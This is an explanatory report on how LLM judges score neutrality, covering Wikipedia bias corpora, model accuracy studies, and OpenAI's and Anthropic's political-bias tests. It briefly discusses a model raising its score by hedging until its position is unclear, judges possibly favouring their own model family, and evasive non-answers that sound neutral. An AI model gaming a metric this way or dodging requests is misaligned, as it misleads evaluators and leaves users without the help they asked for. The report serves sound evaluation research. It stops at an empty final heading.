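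Real revisions are a good source of further edits. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) draws on Wikipedia, where editors replace loaded phrases such as "pilfered from" with neutral ones such as "based on". *The MediaSpin Dataset* (2024) covers changes to news headlines, including added words such as "brutal" and "slams". It also reports that automated classifiers detect slanted words more reliably than missing information. The manager should therefore include some deletions, such as cutting the sentence that gives a clinic's infection rate, which should lower a score for balance without affecting a score for praise.

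The harmless edits need as much care as the loaded ones. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses swaps such as "said" for "stated" and "Monday" for "Tuesday" to measure how often any change of wording changes a model's answer. If harmless swaps change the answer 10% of the time, and loaded words also change it 10% of the time, there is no evidence that the model recognises loaded words. Rating the unedited text several times shows how much of this variation is random.

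The manager can also keep the text and reverse the criterion, for instance from "uses a friendly tone" to "avoids a friendly tone". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with criteria for medical answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of pairs. Another small model wrote the replacement answers and criteria, so some of these failures may come from poor test material.

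### Checking the edits

A language model can produce thousands of edits with little effort, but some of them will be wrong. Chen and colleagues asked a model to add harmless padding, but it kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim to the text. Telling the model to stop didn't work, so they wrote a program to reject those phrases.

An undetected fault can produce a convincing false result. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a judge that chose the correct answer about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English because a software setting had cut many of the wrong Turkish answers down to a few words. The gap persisted when the Turkish sample grew from 50 items to 500, but disappeared once Ballı corrected the setting. None of the statistical checks detected the fault, and Ballı found it only by reading the answers.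 Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything.

People should also read the apparent failures. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual review of 937 cases in which a model seemed to have failed a test of this kind, and only about 60% were real faults. The manager might find, for example, that "phone" does sound less formal than "call" to some patients, so the changed verdict was not a fault.

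### Screening judges for a dental coach

Some developers have no human labels, not even for the direction of an edit. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the team narrowed down a list of judges before asking any expert to grade answers. Five judges each scored 1,200 answers that two small language models had written as feedback for dental hygiene students. Three of the judges could run on the institution's own computers, and the other two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They scored seven qualities, including correctness, relevance and safety, but not tone or neutrality.

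The checks on the raw scores could identify a judge whose output was missing, off the scale or always the same. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six batches, so those scores couldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

DeShong and colleagues compared each local judge's rankings with those of the commercial judges. On six of the seven qualities, Granite-4.2-30B agreed with the commercial judges less than they agreed with each other, and it was dropped. For two other local judges, agreement with the commercial judges was not detectably different from agreement among the commercial judges on six qualities. This doesn't rule out smaller differences, or mistakes that all the judges share. The researchers found no clear case of a judge favouring models from its own family, although a test of this size could have missed a small bias.

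One of the coaching models failed to stop at the end of 35 of its answers, which accidentally created something like a sensitivity test. Nearly all of these answers continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the length limit. Four judges scored them much lower for relevance than the other answers from the same batches. But Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.979, compared with 0.992 for the others, which is good evidence that it was insensitive to irrelevant text.

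GPT-6.1 Sol scored the 35 answers slightly higher than the others for completeness, and DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure. That conclusion is less secure, because rambling after the end of an answer doesn't remove any of the earlier clinical points, so a judge could reasonably leave the completeness score unchanged. The 35 answers also responded to different questions from most of the others, whereas a proper edit test compares two versions of the same answer.

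The screening also couldn't show which judge was right when they disagreed. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39 answers that no other judge flagged. It may have caught problems the others missed or raised false alarms, and an expert would have to read the answers to find out.

### When people disagree about the direction

An edit can test a judge only if people agree on what the edit should do. Chen and colleagues had to discard two of their five types of supposedly harmless edit for this reason. One added a short description of something the sentence had already named, and annotator agreement on it was only 0.404. One annotator thought describing a thing more precisely changed the claim, but the other two usually thought it didn't. Both discarded types made sentences longer, so the reported S of 0.945 doesn't show whether the judges would keep their verdicts when a sentence gets longer.

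The same rule would exclude the hospital's hardest case. If the manager deletes "pioneering" from the clinic sentence, the editor will say that the sentence is more neutral, and the nurse will say that nothing has changed because the word was factual. The edit misses the 75% threshold, so the rule excludes it and every other edit that depends on the disputed meaning. S and R then measure how the judge handles additions such as "magnificent", and a judge could score perfectly on both while always siding with the editor or always with the nurse.

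Splitting "neutral" into "free of praise" and "no stronger than the facts" makes some of these edits usable again. The editor and the nurse might well agree that deleting "pioneering" removes praise but doesn't correct an exaggeration if the clinic was first. The manager could then measure how well a judge applies each definition, but the hospital would still have to decide which one its pages should meet.

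## Neutral wording checked against editors' and annotators' decisions

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have already written down what they mean by a neutral point of view (NPOV), a choice the hospital still has to make. They have revised sentences to meet that definition for more than two decades. Researchers can compare a language model's judgments with those revisions, in which editors apply a published policy instead of their own sense of "neutral".

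### What Wikipedia means by neutral

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy into tone and due weight. Tone covers wording. An article shouldn't state an opinion as a fact, such as by calling someone "the greatest", or a fact as an opinion, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." Due weight means covering each viewpoint in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. It is usually harder to assess than tone because the assessor has to know the sources.

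The policy requires an article to summarize its sources fairly, so if reliable sources are harsh about someone, a neutral article will be harsh too. Johnson and colleagues give the example of "dictator", which may be a slur in one article and an accurate reflection of the sources in another.

The newspaper editor is probably right under this policy, because "pioneering" in the clinic sentence looks like an opinion in the writer's own voice. The nurse could make the same point by writing that the clinic performed the country's first operation of its kind and citing a source.

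A judge given only one sentence can assess its tone but not whether the surrounding article gives each view due weight. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, think simple classifiers are largely suitable for checking the tone of short excerpts. They are more cautious about LLM judges, partly because nearly all commercial models were trained on Wikipedia, which may affect how they assess it.

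### How revisions became labels

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* introduced the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, which most of this research uses. The researchers started with 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 for which the editor gave neutrality as a reason. They dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence, altered more than half of the words, corrected spelling or grammar, or added references. This left about 181,000 before-and-after sentence pairs. They also kept about 386,000 neighbouring sentences that the editors left unchanged.

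In this corpus, a sentence counts as biased if someone revised it for neutrality, and as neutral if it is the revised version or if an editor changed the sentence next to it. "Go is the deepest game in the world" is therefore labeled biased and the editor's replacement, "Go is one of the deepest games in the world", is labeled neutral, though a newspaper editor would presumably object to both.

These labels have an advantage over ratings from people recruited for a study, because each label records a decision somebody made while trying to improve an article. The editors also tended to be experienced. People with less than a month on Wikipedia made 15% of these revisions, compared with 34% of revisions in general. The researchers read 500 of the pairs and found that 94.4% of the changes concerned bias.

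That check doesn't show that other editors would have made the same change, or that the change lasted more than a few minutes. The label also leaves out the article around the sentence. For example, the corpus labels as biased a sentence saying that people can see a long way across Illinois and Lake Michigan in clear weather, and nothing in the sentence shows what the editor objected to.

An editor who fixes one sentence has not confirmed that the neighbouring sentences are neutral, and may not have read them. If one of them contains the word "renowned", a judge that flags it will lose a point for what may be a correct answer. The corpus is also of little use for testing judgments of due weight, because it consists of single sentences and excludes revisions that added references.

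The hospital could build a similar set from its own revision history. It would help if a second staff member labelled a sample of the sentences without seeing the first person's decisions. This would measure how often the two agree, a figure the Wikipedia corpus lacks for its editors.

### Three older models

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, which were in common use when the team first released the work in 2024. Each model labelled 300 sentences, half of them biased originals and half editors' rewrites. Some prompts barely defined neutrality, some quoted the NPOV policy, and some also described the kinds of biased language in the corpus. The team tested each version with and without ten labelled examples.

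Average accuracy was 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4 did best, at 63%, when given the policy and no examples. More elaborate methods, including one that gave the model worked explanations of 20 labelled sentences, raised this only to 64%. Quoting the policy made no statistically significant difference for any of the three models.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased. Mistral-Medium made the opposite mistake and missed many of the biased sentences, while GPT-4's errors were evenly split between the two kinds. All three received the same sentences and prompts, so the differences came from the models. If a website switched from one model to another, the number of sentences flagged as biased could jump even if its pages had not changed.

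All three did best on sentences with an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant". They often went wrong when a sentence reported someone else's opinion. One neutral sentence said that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 flagged it as an opinion stated as a fact. The hospital's word list made the same mistake with the patient's quoted compliment.

People find this work hard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky in which crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37% of the time. But choosing one word from a sentence is harder than choosing between two labels, so that figure isn't comparable to the models' 64%. Having a panel of Wikipedia editors label the same 300 sentences would give a better baseline, though the researchers note that such a panel may be hard to recruit.

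### Rewrites that editors and readers judge differently

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased sentences, and compared the results with what Wikipedia's editors had done. They used two measures:

recall = share of the words removed by the editor that GPT-4 also removed

precision = share of the words removed by GPT-4 that the editor also removed

GPT-4 usually changed the words that had bothered the editor (recall was 0.79), but it also changed many others (precision was 0.37). It added or removed about 14 words per sentence on average, compared with about 4 for the editors. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. When an editor changed only the word "unfortunately" in a sentence about a language spoken in Java, GPT-4 rewrote other parts as well. Telling GPT-4 to change as few words as possible helped, but precision still reached only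 0.47 at best, and recall fell to 0.67.

The researchers then showed rewrites of 44 sentences to 147 crowdworkers in the United States, without saying who had written which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time. They also judged it more fluent 57% or 65% of the time, depending on which prompt GPT-4 had been given.

Some of the preference for GPT-4 may come from the way it tidied up grammar and phrasing, since a smoother sentence may seem more impartial even if it isn't. The crowdworkers were also beginners, who typically got two of the three practice questions right. They made well over a thousand choices, but about only 44 sentences, a small sample of the biased writing on Wikipedia.

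Still, the two groups could prefer different texts without either being wrong. An editor has to consider whether a change keeps the original meaning and whether other volunteers will have to check it, which favours deleting one word. The crowdworkers answered separate questions about neutrality, fluency and added or removed information, so they could pick a long rewrite as more neutral without considering either concern. The editors' view should count for more in deciding whether a sentence complies with Wikipedia's policy, because their community writes and enforces it. A hospital that wants patients to find its website impartial has more reason to ask patients than editors.

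If developers tuned a judge to match the crowdworkers, a writing tool trained on its marks would probably learn to change more than Wikipedia's editors want. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) made a similar complaint, that text from language models often breaks the NPOV policy because it is too positive or promotional, and said they revised it heavily before using it. The two findings are compatible because these editors were describing language models' writing in general, while the crowdworkers compared repairs to sentences that an editor had already marked as biased.

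### Three Claude models and four prompts

Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, ran a similar test on somewhat newer models. They used 400 sentences from the corpus, 201 labelled biased and 199 labelled neutral, and four prompts. The first contained only the question of whether the sentence was biased or neutral. The second told the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and listed four principles from the policy. The third explained each principle, and the fourth, the longest, added examples.

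| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 51.75% | 63.00% | 58.00% |
| Policy listed | 67.75% | 65.00% | 56.00% |
| Policy explained | 69.00% | 65.50% | 56.50% |
| Policy explained, with examples | 67.00% | 63.50% | 60.00% |

Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, had both the worst result and the best. With the bare prompt, it called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral and found only 15 of the 201 biased ones. Its accuracy rose by 17 points when the prompt described the policy, and nearly all of that gain came with the short list of principles. The explanations added 1.25 points, or five more correct judgments, and the examples made no significant difference to its accuracy.

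Here are its verdicts with the policy explained:

| | Model: biased | Model: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus label: biased | 137 | 64 | 201 |
| Corpus label: neutral | 60 | 139 | 199 |
| Total | 197 | 203 | 400 |

Ahamed and colleagues don't report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, but it follows from this table:

observed agreement = (137 + 139) ÷ 400 = 0.69

chance agreement = (201 ÷ 400 × 197 ÷ 400) + (199 ÷ 400 × 203 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.50

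kappa = (0.69 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.38

With the bare prompt, kappa is only about 0.04, so the policy prompt raised Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the corpus labels from almost none to a modest amount.

The gap between this 69% and the 64% for GPT-4 is weak evidence that models have improved, because the two tests seem to have used different neutral sentences. Ashkinaze and colleagues used editors' rewrites, which can differ from a biased original by a single word. Ahamed and colleagues appear to have used neighbouring sentences that editors had left unchanged, which are probably easier to tell apart from biased ones. These sentences are also shorter, averaging about 23 tokens against 28, so a judge could get a slight clue from length alone.

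### What the longer prompts changed

The three longer prompts explain the policy, but they also include an instruction, missing from the bare prompt, to count even slight violations as biased. That instruction, rather than the explanation, may have raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy. It lowers the threshold for flagging a sentence, and the model had flagged only 22 sentences without it, so it could flag many more.

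Ashkinaze and colleagues' results are consistent with this. All their main prompts, including the one with almost no definition, told the models to count slight violations, and adding the policy then made little difference. The two studies used different models, so this is only weak evidence. Ahamed and colleagues could have tested the explanation by adding only the sentence about slight violations to the bare prompt.

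Sonnet 4.5's flags remained about as accurate when it flagged more sentences. With the bare prompt, 15 of its 22 flags matched a biased label (68%), and with the policy explained, 137 of 197 did (70%). The model could evidently recognise many more biased sentences than it had flagged at first. Superficial changes to a prompt may matter less than a change of threshold. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, 86.25% of the judges' ratings stayed the same when the researchers formulated the prompt differently.

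The policy leaves enough room for interpretation that two research teams working from it reached opposite views of the phrase "claims to". An example in the longest prompt marks "claims to cure cancer" as a violation and offers "is used to treat cancer" as the neutral version. Ashkinaze and colleagues discuss a sentence about an alternative-medicine clinic that "can treat" many conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat", and the researchers thought GPT-4 had arguably applied the policy more faithfully. Settling this wording is important for a hospital, because "is used to treat" can make an unproven remedy sound established.

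Ahamed and colleagues also asked which kind of bias each of the 201 biased sentences contained. In the corpus researchers' own sample, 25% of pairs involved epistemological bias, meaning wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable, such as "exposed" instead of "described". At that rate, about 50 of the 201 sentences would contain it, but the reported counts ranged from 1 to 32 depending on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness when they edited scientific claims. Judges often missed an added intensifier or a deleted "may".

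### Why 69% on a balanced test means many false alarms

Half of the test sentences were biased, which is convenient for measuring accuracy but not typical of a real website. Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged 68% of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 30% of the neutral ones. If the hospital's website had 1,000 sentences, 50 of them promotional, and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would flag 34 of the 50 and about 286 of the other 950, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

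Ahamed and colleagues see it as a strength that the two kinds of error were about equally common, because the model wasn't skewed towards either label. But on a site where most sentences are fine, equal error rates produce far more false alarms than misses. The hospital might prefer a stricter threshold for flagging sentences, even though it would miss more promotional ones.

### Fourteen medical sentences

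Ahamed and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the corpus label on 64.3% of medical sentences, compared with 31.0% overall, and they present this as a sign that professional language causes errors. This result is the most relevant to a hospital but also the least secure, because it is based on only 14 medical sentences. The model disagreed with the label on nine of them, wrongly flagging four and missing bias in five.

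With so few sentences, the true rate could be very different. The 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's method, runs from about 39% to 84%. If the model had matched the label on two more sentences, the rate would have been 50%.

Medical text may well be harder, since even the bottom of that interval is above the overall rate of 31%. But medical was the worst of nine groups, and the worst of several small groups often looks bad by chance. If medical sentences were no harder than the rest, 9 or more disagreements in 14 would happen about 1% of the time. The chance of a result this surprising in at least one of nine groups is as high as about 9%.

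The topic groups are rough because the researchers assigned sentences by keyword. A sentence containing "treatment" counted as medical, even if it was about the treatment of prisoners. Two of the published rates are also impossible, since no whole number out of 9 legal sentences gives 31.4% and none out of 63 cultural sentences gives 35.2%. Like the medical result, some of the other topic results are based on very few sentences. The perfect precision reported for science and technology is based on three flagged sentences.

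The medical figure is a reason for the hospital's web manager to run a test on the hospital's own pages. With 200 sentences and a disagreement rate near 64%, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 70%.

### Newer models and the position of the problem

Labelling a sentence that someone has already picked out is easier than finding the problem in a whole article. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested the harder task on six models newer than Sonnet 4.5, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The test covered 50 news articles, on subjects such as migration and the war in Ukraine, and nine "triggers", which are features of a text that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts. Two examples are authority bias, where a person's credentials replace evidence, and negativity bias, where the text gives bad news too much weight.

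These overlap with breaches of NPOV but are not the same, and in both cases it is hard to tell a loaded passage from a plain one. Two trained annotators marked each article separately, and one of the researchers then decided the final labels.

Fettach and De Bie scored the results with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × number of matches ÷ (number the model marked + number in the final labels)

If a model marks 30 passages, the final labels contain 20, and 5 of them match, F1 is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. These are the best results from any model, each after seeing ten annotated articles:

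| Task | Best model | One annotator against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Which triggers the article contains (F1) | 0.685 | 0.745 |
| Articles with exactly the right set of triggers | 13% | 36% |
| Where the triggers are (F1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The models came close to people in naming the triggers in an article, but did less than half as well at locating them. One trigger, the repetition of a claim, inflates these scores because it occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Without it, the models' best F1 for location falls to 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the annotators.

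The models tended to react to wording that often accompanies a trigger. On average, they reported negativity bias in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final labels. Many of the passages they wrongly marked contained a negative word, a reference to an expert or a mention of the past. In one article without triggers, all six models reported authority bias where the writer had only cited a health agency for a fact, and negativity bias where the writer had only given the number of deaths.

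The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the annotators worked from a full codebook and the models had only one-line definitions. One annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11, which suggests they set different thresholds for the same definition. Stronger models have come out since, and a fuller prompt might help them too.

For the hospital, the location of a flag matters as much as the verdict. An editor can check a flagged phrase and decide whether to change it. If the judge flags only the page as containing biased language, or marks the wrong sentence, the editor has to search the page again. A hospital website is also full of the cues that misled these models, since it has good reasons to cite health agencies and report deaths and infections. The manager's test set should include plenty of neutral sentences that contain these cues.

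## Political neutrality scored by developers and outside auditors

Wikipedia's editors share a policy and leave a record of how they apply it, but no such record exists for a chatbot's answers about immigration. Companies that want to test their chatbots for political neutrality therefore have to define it themselves. In late 2025, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) each published a test that uses an LLM judge, and they defined neutrality quite differently.

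Both companies also had a commercial reason to want a good score. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes an executive order from President Trump that requires chatbots to be free of political bias if their makers do business with the US government. Axios adds that the order's definition of bias leans towards supporting the government's position on contentious issues.

### OpenAI's list of faults

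OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question begins, "Our country is being invaded".

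OpenAI then wrote reference answers to show what an objective reply looks like under its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The version in force, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced in February 2025, tells models to be objective by default and not to steer users with an agenda, while being willing to explore any perspective. From the faults it saw in its models' answers, OpenAI derived five kinds of bias, which it calls axes:

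| Axis | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out legitimate viewpoints when the user didn't ask for one side |
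| Political refusals | Declining to answer without a good reason |

The judge is GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test. For each axis, it lists the faults it finds and gives a score. It then gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports what it calls worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Their answers were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

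OpenAI also ran the judge on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, so the figure can't show how often ChatGPT is biased when someone asks about a topic like abortion. If only one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

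### Reference answers that lose marks

OpenAI acknowledges that even its own reference answers don't score zero, and attributes this to a strict rubric. The rubric may be the reason, since the judge has to list every fault it can find and may flag phrases that the Model Spec allows. But the judge may also be flagging faults that aren't there, or the reference answers may favor one side. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that a moderate opinion between left and right is itself a political position, so even a carefully balanced answer may not be neutral to everyone.

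These explanations need different fixes, and the test can't easily distinguish between them. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the judge's accuracy, but when the judge marks one down, the judge or the answer could be wrong. OpenAI also wrote both the answers and the rubric, as well as the standard they are based on.

If an ideal answer can score above zero, GPT-5 might have improved more than OpenAI claims. Suppose the reference answers scored 0.05. GPT-4o scored 0.107, and a score 30% lower is about 0.075. The gap from the reference answers would then have fallen from 0.057 to 0.025, or by 56%. The estimate for real traffic is also hard to interpret, because "signs of bias" must then mean a score above some cutoff, and OpenAI doesn't say what the cutoff is.

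An October 2025 article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias". This is a little harsh, because the five axes are an operational definition and a reader can disagree with each of them. But the axes describe faults in how a model talks about politics and don't specify which viewpoints count as legitimate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues objected to the same gap in the rubric.

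### Anthropic's matched pairs

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presented a test that needs no ideal answers. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 US political topics. The requests in each pair take opposing sides but ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another for the Republicans'. Other pairs ask for stories, jokes, opinions or evidence.

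The main measure is even-handedness. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the test, says that similar helpfulness depends on evidence and persuasiveness for arguments, and on coverage, clarity and accuracy for explanations. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%.

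| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model reads before a conversation starts. Claude ran with a system prompt instructing it to be balanced on political questions and use neutral terms, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from these instructions. Gemini ranked first without a system prompt, so a model can score well without one.

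The score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that gave liberals the better answer in every uneven pair would get the same percentage as one that favoured each side in half of them. The judge's choices between A and B contain that information, but the headline figure combines them.

Anthropic's other two measures apply to single answers. One is the refusal rate, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The other is the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later, which moved the model from last of these four to second.

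A higher score for opposing views isn't obviously better. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as acknowledging the other side. But Anthropic defines a 5 as an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. A model could therefore raise its score by writing less clearly, which would poorly serve someone who asked for a persuasive essay.

### Two judges read "even-handed" differently

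To see whether the results depended on the judge, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade each model's answers to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55 because most pairs were even-handed. This implies that the two judges would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

Anthropic compares the 92% with the 85% agreement it found among people in a similar task, and concludes that the models were more consistent. That conclusion also depends on the mix of labels. If the people rated harder pairs and their chance agreement was 50%, their kappa would be 0.70, well above the models' 0.55. Consistency is also evidence only of reliability. Agreement between Claude's verdicts and people's would be better evidence that Claude was measuring even-handedness, but Anthropic doesn't report how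 often they matched.

The two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff read the disputed pairs and found two patterns. In some, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, perhaps saying only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. In others, both answers were helpful, but one was clearer and argued its case better. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs when Claude failed them.

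Both judges had the same written criterion. Claude seems to have judged whether the two sides got equally good work, while GPT-5 was more likely to accept two answers that both seemed reasonable. This looks like ambiguity collapse, but the rubric supports Claude's reading more strongly because it lists persuasiveness and clarity among the things to compare. Some of the gap may instead come from how the verdicts were obtained. Claude's came from probabilities and GPT-5's from the option it printed, and Anthropic says it couldn't calibrate the two perfectly.

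This is Anthropic's own investigation of a competitor's model, but readers who doubt the conclusion can check it against the published rubric and requests.

Anthropic also correlated the two judges' overall scores for the models and got 0.86 for even-handedness. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, and Llama 4 is so far from the others that it probably accounts for much of the correlation. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the judges would rank the other five in the same order.

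### Departure from a standard against symmetry

OpenAI measures how far each answer departs from a standard, while Anthropic's main measure compares how a model handles two opposing sides. The hospital could use either method to test a chatbot for its website. Suppose patients ask whether to have a knee operation or physiotherapy. With OpenAI's method, the web manager would list faults, such as pressing one treatment on a patient who hasn't asked for a recommendation, and count them in each answer. With Anthropic's, the manager would ask the chatbot for one leaflet in favour of surgery and another in favour of physiotherapy, and compare their quality.

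A chatbot can do well on one test and badly on the other:

| Imaginary chatbot | Departure from a standard | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly with whoever is asking | Poor, because it amplifies the user's stance | Good, because both sides get the same treatment |
| Writes any one-sided essay on request, but argues better for one party | Good, because each essay does what the user asked | Poor, because one side gets better work |
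| Gives everyone the same empty reply | Poor, because it refuses to engage | Good, because the replies are equally unhelpful |

Anthropic's separate measure of refusals would catch the third chatbot. The first is harder for Anthropic to catch because it flatters both sides equally. OpenAI would have trouble with the second. It compared scores for liberal and conservative questions, but a dull essay and a brilliant one could score the same if both are free of the faults on its list.

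Symmetry also causes problems when the evidence favours one side. If trials showed that physiotherapy worked better for most patients with a certain injury, equally persuasive leaflets for physiotherapy and for the alternative would mislead some of them. Axios cites studies in which models that stick to the facts can look politically biased because the facts favour one side of a dispute. Wikipedia avoids this by asking for due weight instead of equal weight. Anthropic's rubric includes accuracy for explanations and advice, but not for essays that argue a case.

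A standard can put the facts first when the evidence favors one side. But someone has to decide what the facts are and which viewpoints are legitimate, and users who reject those decisions will reject the score.

The published results don't show how much the two definitions differ in practice, because GPT-5 is the only model in both tests. OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased than OpenAI's older models, and Anthropic found it less even-handed than four rivals. These findings can both be true, since they compare GPT-5 with different models.

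### When a company's model grades its own neutrality

One objection to both tests is that a company shouldn't have its own model judge its own neutrality. The judge may favour text like its own. Even if it doesn't, it may have learned the same idea of objectivity as the model under test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI built the bias test partly to help train its models. If the Spec's idea of objectivity has a slant, a model that follows the Spec closely will get a good score from a judge that follows it too.

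Anthropic's training and testing overlap in a similar way. The company trained Claude on statements such as one expressing a wish to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and then tested for roughly that. A good score shows that the training worked, but not that the company trained for the right thing.

Anthropic answers the objection better than OpenAI does. It published its requests and the judge's full instructions, so a competitor can run the test with another judge or rewrite the criterion. OpenAI published only sample questions and a simplified version of its instructions. Anthropic's second judge came from a competitor, and in the main results Claude finished slightly behind Gemini and Grok, which is hard to explain if the judge simply prefers models from its own family.

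GPT-5 regraded answers to Anthropic's requests using Anthropic's rubric, so this cross-grading couldn't show whether different requests or another definition of neutrality would have changed the ranking. Anthropic concedes that very different measures are possible and might give quite different results. The two judges may also share mistakes. Neither company reports asking readers from different parties whether the answers seemed slanted.

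### What the companies have used since

Anthropic has continued to use its test. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, almost the same as for the 2025 models. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show improvement, though the test can still detect if a model gets worse.

System cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with new models, still have a section on political bias and even-handedness. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that it performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity overall. The card also introduced multi-turn tests of election integrity, in which Opus 5 had fewer failures and borderline answers than Opus 4.8. The 2025 test examined only single replies, so it couldn't catch a model that gradually gave in to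 a persistent user. The new tests partly address this gap, though election integrity is a narrower subject than political neutrality.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer, so tone is largely up to the user.

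The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. If so, most of the old reference answers probably still fit. The rule against inferring a perspective also suits the 2025 questions, because a model could easily infer one from a charged question. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Neither article mentions a new bias test to measure the shortfall.

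### Four judges on two encyclopedias

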